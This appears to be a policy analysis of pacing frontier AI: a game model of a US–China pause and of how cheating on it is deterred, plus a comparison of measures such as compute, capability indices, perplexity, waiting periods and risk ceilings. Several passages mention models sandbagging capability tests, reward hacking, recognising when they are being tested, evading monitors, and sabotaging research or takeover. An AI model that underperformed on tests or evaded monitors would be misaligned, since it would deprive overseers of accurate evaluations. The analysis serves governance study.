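Here K is the leader's compute and x is the share it spends on capability research. The productivity of that research, φ(F), rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1 because better AI helps with the work. The exponent of one half is the research elasticity, which is close to the 0.4 in the AI Futures Model. With this exponent, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so if compute doubles every six months, research speed doubles every twelve months. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from F = 0 to F = 1.

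The follower has two sources of progress:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, which is what the follower learns from the leader, for example by adopting its methods or training on its models' outputs. In Gan's calibration, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy and must close the rest of the gap mostly through its own, much slower research, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

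If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed a, and the gap at the start were G, the catch-up time would be

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

For a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, δG/a is about 3.9. After one year of the pause, the follower has four times the chips and does its own research twice as fast. That halves δG/a and cuts the catch-up time to about 8.2 months. After two years, the follower's research is four times as fast, and catching up takes about 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up itself, gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

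The gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout the pause, so anyone who judged the agreement by testing those models would see no change while the time to respond fell by half. Inspection rules that work at the start of a pause can also fail later. If inspectors take ten months to discover a secret program, they can find one that begins at the start of the pause before it overtakes the leader, but not one that begins in month 12.

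### When cheating pays

The rest of the model is a game in which each government chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. Each values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4. The two share control equally unless one gets ahead alone. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

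| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances while its rival waits | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both governments prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would do best by advancing while the other waits. Each can credibly threaten to restart its own program if it discovers cheating in time, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting while the other advances is worth only 0.6.

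Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m findings a month. If they have a window of w months, they catch a cheater in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater they catch ends up in a race, and one they miss gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if m is at least

ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w

Halving the window, w, doubles the level of monitoring needed, m. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither government will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. The monitoring needed reaches that maximum when w is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the leader can restart immediately, the window equals the follower's catch-up time.

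| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but the monitoring would cost so much that both governments would rather race.

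Deterrence in this sense gives little security. At the start of the pause, inspectors who meet the requirement have only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. A government that cheated because it miscalculated, or because it valued control more than Gan assumes, would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for. Meeting the condition also means only that cooperation is possible, because a government that expects the other to race still does best by racing.

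### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
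| Follower's own research is 27% as fast as the leader's, instead of 13% | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research is 42% as fast | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader, and no diffusion | never |
| Equal countries, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Full-speed progress from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

With cheap monitoring, cooperation still holds at month 31.8. The three-year pause then has only 4.2 months left, and a cheater would need longer than that to catch up, so the leader restarts on schedule first and the game no longer applies.

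Matched safety research helps because it makes a mutual pause safer. In Gan's main example, the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. Bringing it up to the leader's level reduces the simulated risk of a compliant three-year pause by 32%. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both governments will pay for more monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

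A pause ends sooner when the rivals are more alike. A follower that relies on diffusion slows down as it approaches the leader, but one that relies on its own research doesn't, and that research speeds up as chips accumulate. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, an agreement could start only if monitoring cost less. At half the cost, the critical window is 3.45 months, so these rivals could cooperate at first.

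When countries have equally capable models, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. Gan therefore has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, cooperation can last about a year, but if six months is enough, cooperation can't begin.

### Assumed and measured compute growth

Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, well above the 2.6-fold that Epoch AI measured for installed compute. In Gan's equations, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to about month 26 if compute grows at the measured rate and the follower still starts 12 months from catching up.

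The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold, which would bring the date forward to about month 17. This measure is more relevant if the secret program consists mainly of AI systems doing research, while peak compute is a better guide if experiments and training runs limit its progress. But agent capacity probably won't keep growing so fast. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the H200, but the next step, to Rubin, should bring only about a 2.2-fold gain. Gan's fourfold growth is therefore on the high side for a pause that starts in the next few years.

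How long a pause can last also depends on the chips the follower can get, and China's supply may grow more slowly than the world's. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access to foreign data centers provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips provide another fifth. Since November 19, a US rule has required licenses for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. In Gan's model, research speed scales with the square root of compute, so losing a quarter of its compute would slow China's own research by only about 13%.

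How much compute a country can hide may matter more than how fast its chip stock grows. In Gan's example, a cheating follower secretly runs its normal research program at full strength. If inspectors could limit it to a tenth of the chips, it would need 20 months of compute growth to regain the full amount. Every catch-up time in the table would then be 20 months later, and the last supportable date would fall after the end of the three-year pause. Inspectors who can find nearly all the large data centers would therefore help the agreement more than a modest slowdown in chip sales.

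### Doubts about the model

Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control in the game. The cost of monitoring is also a guess. Doubling it results in no agreement, while halving it results in one that lasts almost the whole three years. The conclusion that catch-up time falls as chips accumulate requires much weaker assumptions than the date of month 18.9 does.

The risks in the game are also milder than those in Gan's own simulations, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a compliant three-year pause has a 2.3% chance. With those figures, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough that the leader's threat to join one works, but cooperation can then be sustained only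 until month 10.4. The first months of an agreement might therefore be the hardest for the governments that take the danger most seriously.

A successful breakout may not be decisive. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full three years. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches F = 1 first, in month 39.6, because its own research is much faster and the follower no longer has anyone to copy. The follower's cheating therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to coerce the leader. Cheating by the leader might be the greater danger, but Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to it. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the date can move earlier, to month 12.4.

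The game also leaves out false alarms, which could make an agreement harder to keep, and repeated renewals, which could make it easier. It assumes that a pause would not affect compute growth, even if the pause changed investment in chips.

### What a US slowdown would do to China

Gan calls the leader and the follower generic, but bases their positions on the AI Futures Project's estimates for the United States and China. The project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up after an American halt. Because Gan fitted the model to these figures, it does not independently support them.

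The size of the lead is fairly well established. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. An analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months to this estimate, because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while before releasing them.

How much China depends on following the United States is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk relies mainly on work by the Institute for Progress, which finds that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that gap alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies make up 6.5 of those months through distillation.

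ChinaTalk puts the total benefit of following the leading company somewhat higher. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind another rider. A company a few months behind can buy the same specialized training data for much less, copy methods others have already tested, and sometimes steal secrets.

Other figures suggest a large compute gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

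Even so, these gaps are smaller than the one in Gan's main example, where the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute (about 6%) does research a quarter as fast. That is close to the case in which the follower's research is 27% as fast, where it catches up in 9.1 months instead of 12 and cooperation lasts only until month 8. The comparison assumes that both countries use their compute equally well and devote similar shares of it to research, but it suggests that Gan's main example underestimates how quickly China could catch up.

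American companies have recently begun to cut off diffusion. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says its safeguards have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that such safeguards have helped delay the next flagship model from Zhipu (Z.ai). Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

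Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that anti-distillation measures affect post-training soon, while compute limits would mainly hurt the large pretraining runs for new flagships. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9 if diffusion is halved, and to 13.5 if the follower's own research slows by a quarter.

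ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down on its own and probably keep its lead. If regulators limited American companies' compute, they would lose less ground than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. Chinese companies would also have fewer American advances to follow. If American companies instead held finished models back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries would hardly change.

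Gan's simulations partly support this. If the leader halts alone for a year and moves its research compute to safety, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% in a one-year mutual pause. An agreement is valuable because it can last longer, and a two-year mutual pause lowers the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to reach F = 1 can make the other's AI harmless. If the follower instead completes its own program, the risk after a two-year mutual pause is 79%.

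A leader can also slow down without halting. In Gan's main example, the leader keeps its lead if it spends at least 0.86% of its compute on capability research. If the follower's research is a quarter as fast as the leader's, the minimum is about 3%. But at these minimums the lead shrinks almost to nothing, leaving no time to respond to a surprise. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore holds better for a moderate slowdown than for a drastic one.

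The size of the lead may not determine what the US government does. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Gan's critical window could provide one, but only after someone decides how much control over AI is worth.

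### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project recommends, rather than predicts, the US-Chinese agreement in its scenario Plan A. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, partly through a pause that starts in 2035, at the level of top human experts. Both countries declare their compute, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited data centers.

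Five years is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. If compute doubled every six months for five years, the total stock would grow about a thousandfold, and the follower's own research would be 32 times as fast as at the start. From Gan's starting position, the follower would then catch up in about a month. If compute instead grew at the measured rate of 2.6-fold a year, catching up would take about two and a half months.

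In Plan A, hardware growth slows after 2033 to a little less than a doubling each year. At that rate, cooperation is supportable for about three years under Gan's equations, which is still two years short of the planned restart. Plan A's pause also comes at a much higher level of capability than Gan's. If AI makes research ten times as productive by then, a secret program of a given size could move much faster.

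hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary* that Plan A would have all frontier companies publish their algorithms. Inspectors would more easily understand what each company was doing, which should make monitoring cheaper. But the two countries would also become more alike, which leaves less time to respond in Gan's model.

Plan A's threat to destroy a cheater's data centers would make a pause last longer. In the version Forethought describes, the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. In Gan's game, a cheater that inspectors catch still gets a payoff of 1.0 from the race that follows. If it got nothing, the critical window would fall from 6.89 months to about 4.4. The threat works only against chips whose location the other side knows, so the other side would still need to search for hidden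 ones.

The effect of the accumulated hardware also depends on how dangerous AI would be without a pause. Forethought points out that if rapid self-improvement by AI were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could add little risk. But if the risk of extinction were only 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented such rapid improvement, the extra chips could make the outcome much worse.

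Gan suggests detection standards that tighten over time, or an earlier restart. Negotiators could go further by halting chip sales for the length of the pause, because catch-up time falls in the model only as compute grows. A follower that needed 12 months to catch up at the start would still need 12 months five years later, unless it secretly found better methods. Chipmakers and their customers would bear much of the cost, and inspectors would have to watch chip factories as well as data centers.

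## Other ways to measure and set the pace

Regulators can set the pace of AI development without counting chips. They could score models on benchmarks, track how well models predict text, make developers wait before using a new model, or cap the estimated risk of catastrophe. The table compares these options with a hardware clock.

| Measure | Does it track danger? | Can outsiders check it? | Can companies game it? | Does it give notice? |
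|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware growth | Poorly when methods improve | Yes, from sales and construction | Chips are hard to hide but easy to reassign | Months to years |
| Capability index | Yes, for skills the benchmarks cover | Only with access to unreleased models | Yes, if models underperform on purpose | Little, since the model must exist first |
| Perplexity | Only for gains from pretraining | Only with access to base models and shared data | Yes, by shifting effort to later training | Some, during pretraining |
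| Waiting period or model-age rule | No | Only from inside the company | Yes, through dates and exemptions | Yes, a fixed delay before AI research use |
| Risk ceiling | Yes, if assessors judge well | Only from inside the company | Yes, by putting pressure on assessors | As far ahead as assessors can forecast |

A figure Anthropic released in December 2026 illustrates the hardware clock's main weakness. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, which came out in 2025. A ranking by training compute would therefore put some of the best models of 2026 below an older one.

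### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index reflects progress from better algorithms and post-training, which a count of chips does not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the index's best scores to April 2024.

The AI Futures Project suggests using an index like this to adjust its compute floors, which leave companies at most 5% of their compute for making models more capable. Suppose a government wants the best internal models to gain no more than 7 points a year, and auditors find that they gain 10. If the score rises in proportion to research effort, effort has to fall by 30%. At the group's research elasticity of 0.4, research compute then has to fall by about 59%, which lowers the 5% share to about 2%. If the company's chips quadruple within a year, the share has to fall again, to about 0.5%, just to keep research compute constant. A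 regulator who sets limits based on measured capability therefore still needs to know how fast hardware is growing.

A government could also use capability scores as a direct limit, which Dario Amodei prefers to caps on compute. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants regulators to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set.

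A general index tracks danger imperfectly because it averages over many skills, most of them harmless. The AI Futures Project would give more weight to risky abilities such as automating AI research. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to Understanding AI, scores much above 93% are nearly impossible because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Harder tests give imprecise results for the most capable models. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so a limit anywhere in that range would be hard to enforce.

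Companies usually want high scores, but a company facing a capability limit would want low scores. It could train a model to underperform on tests of AI research ability, which is known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks to see what it can really do, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging. Private benchmarks would also help.

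A capability index gives less advance notice than data center construction. Epoch AI extends the trend in its index into what it calls a naive forecast, but the index can only score models that already exist, and outsiders usually see only released ones. In December, Anthropic published data on three internal models from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anyone relying on public scores would have missed that jump.

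### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how far those predictions are from the actual text:

loss = −average of ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and lower values are better. A loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

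On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on how well each model predicts the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another.

Pachocki argues that benchmarks last only a few years, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity through every generation of its models. In his view, surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, and later training draws them out. He expects more such abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. He thinks AI could cause a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up.

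He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to current tools that monitor models by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

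The proposal is still only an outline. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't specify the milestone or who would verify it.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over a FLOP count because better pretraining methods lower it even when compute stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity considered it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress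 in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to using loss as a limit, mainly because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

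| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also warns that companies would game the number once it became a target, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with flawed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's larger models showed less misaligned behavior in its automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If the size of the pretrained model is the reason, a cap on pretraining could make models less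 safe at a given level of capability. The evidence is weak, though, because newer models more often recognize when someone is testing them.

Comparing companies would be difficult too. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the published curves but not their heights. Companies could agree on a shared test text, but they would have to keep it out of their training data, and an auditor would need access to the base models to confirm the results.

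A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins, so it gives more notice than a capability index. Kaplan agrees that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't indicate which abilities will appear, and Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance what would emerge at each level.

Equal steps in loss also won't stay equally safe. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a lower bound above zero, but nobody knows its value. Pachocki expects that as models approach this bound, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps.

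Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability benchmarks run after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company. Developers would also wait before using a frontier model to build its successor.

### Waiting periods and model-age rules

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would initially make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research that makes future models more capable.

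In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate and supposes that rapid self-improvement is six generations of Claude away. One 14-day wait per generation would then total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, then

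delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/s)

If a new model doubles the speed of research, waiting 14 days to use it delays progress by 7 days, and waiting 90 days delays it by 45. If the model speeds up research by only a quarter, the delays are about 3 and 18 days. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled over a year, so a single new model probably adds much less than a doubling. Waiting periods therefore delay progress little now, but they would delay it more if each new model sped up research more than the last.

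The AI Futures Project's model-age rule is stricter. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In August 2026, this would have limited Anthropic to models that finished training by November 2025. Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February, so models that old would have led almost none of it.

The rule would also postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get to use models before their developers used them for research, which would give society some time to react. The rule has the largest effect when AI speeds up research most, so people who doubt rapid self-improvement would expect it to have little effect, and the AI Futures Project hopes they will accept it for that reason.

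All of these rules are hard to check from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides which work is capability research and which is exempt safety work. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is also hard to check, because nobody outside saw the original schedule. If the rules became law, auditors inside the company would have to look at what each model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. They would also need to define when training ends, or a company could keep improving an old base model with reinforcement learning.

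Waiting periods also don't measure danger, so they delay a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one. Someone still has to decide which models are "much more capable", and a company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps.

A voluntary wait achieves less than a common rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed and 69 months under a common rule chosen in the companies' joint interest. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its competitors slow down too, but not to the same pace. Anthropic's trial may be mainly useful for showing whether such a rule can work inside a company.

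### Risk ceilings

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit danger directly, rather than indirectly through waiting periods or limits on capability or compute. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk that each company will cause an existential catastrophe over a set future period. The government would average their estimates and forbid companies from exceeding a maximum level of risk.

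In the group's example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. A good risk ceiling might reduce that chance to 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. A 40% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.51. Dividing this by 18 months and three companies gives about 1% per company per month, the figure the group suggests. If the ceiling stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the average would have to be about 0.6%. The group would set the maximum above the average because it expects risk to rise during the takeoff.

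The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1% is enormously high. US aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. But the group thinks companies might still find the 1% limit extremely hard to meet while AI is advancing rapidly.

A risk ceiling gives companies a reason to make AI safer as well as to develop it more slowly. A company could stay under the ceiling by choosing designs whose reasoning people can read, paying for more monitoring, or withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving. Under a compute limit, none of these steps would allow the company to use more compute.

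A ceiling on risk is hard to apply because nobody can observe the risk directly. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic data showing that the company's monitors blocked one in every 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its internal AI agents. That rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot, and assessors would have to judge which. METR's existing risk report contains no quantitative estimates. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

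The public would also find it hard to check the assessors' reasoning. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that McCandlish defended the large redactions in METR's report on Anthropic by arguing that details of what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap.

A government may also be unable to meet both a risk ceiling and a limit on delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a country can delay for 12 months before a rival catches up, so development can take at most 30 months. Without any safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be 57 times the ceiling. Reducing the risk to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings, or about 17 months at 2.9 months per halving if all compute goes to safety research. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57% as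 productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy can meet both limits.

Hardware growth helps in this model. A company could start with only safety research and develop its models later, at the pace it originally planned. If its compute quadruples during a one-year delay, it can match the original pace of capability research with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

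### When a rival keeps racing

Gan also tested pacing rules in the model behind the agreement clock. If the leader is the only developer, a risk ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a model-age rule lowers it to 68%. If the follower races while the leader obeys either rule, global risk rises. The last two columns of the table show where the catastrophe begins, and some rows differ slightly from the total because of rounding.

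| Rule for the leader | Global risk | Begins with the leader | Begins with the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Model-age rule | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Compute floors: 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Pause of 12 months with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |

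The timing of the delay explains this result. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three to cover the second, where three quarters of the risk lies. Risk ceilings and model-age rules mostly slow progress through the second half. During that delay, the follower keeps learning from the leader and nearly catches up. Both countries then have highly dangerous AI for longer, and the follower's safety research is weaker. The follower's contribution to the risk rises by more than the leader's falls.

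Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period. They also increase safety research, which accounts for much of their advantage. If capability research gets 2.5% of compute but safety research gets only the usual 5%, global risk is 57%.

The harm from ceilings depends on Gan's assumption that all danger ends when either country completes the takeoff, which a ceiling delays. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own program, global risk is 99% with or without the ceiling and 97% with the model-age rule. Gan also assumes that the follower never slows down in response to the leader's restraint and that the leader never relaxes its ceiling. The AI Futures Project would let the United States raise the ceiling if China sped up, which might avoid the worst outcome.

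Still, the result challenges the group's view that delay is most valuable late in AI development. A late delay also gives a rival time to catch up at the most dangerous stage. Ceilings and model-age rules therefore look better suited to an agreement that binds both countries, while compute floors look better suited to a country acting alone.

### Hardware growth as a backstop

A regulator needs a company's cooperation to measure perplexity, score unreleased models or enforce a waiting period. Hardware growth can support these measures because chip sales, power contracts and construction sites provide evidence of it even when a company or country refuses inspection.

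Comparing compute growth with capability scores can help detect false reports. If a company's compute quadruples and its capability scores hardly change, auditors have a reason to look for sandbagging or unreported models.

Regulators can also use hardware growth to adjust rules that would otherwise weaken. At fourfold annual growth, a company's compute rises 2.8-fold in nine months. A nine-month-old model can run on 2.8 times as many chips as when it was new, so the same minimum age for models allows more AI research each year. Regulators could raise the minimum age or cap the number of copies of a model that a company runs.

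Data center construction also gives assessors advance notice, which capability scores do not, so they could update their risk estimates before a new center opens. They would still need a fixed schedule for these updates, because most 2026 Claude models would not have triggered an alarm set at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Chip counts and model tests would still not reveal better methods at developers that refuse inspection. Other countries may learn of such an advance only when someone releases, uses or leaks a model built with it.
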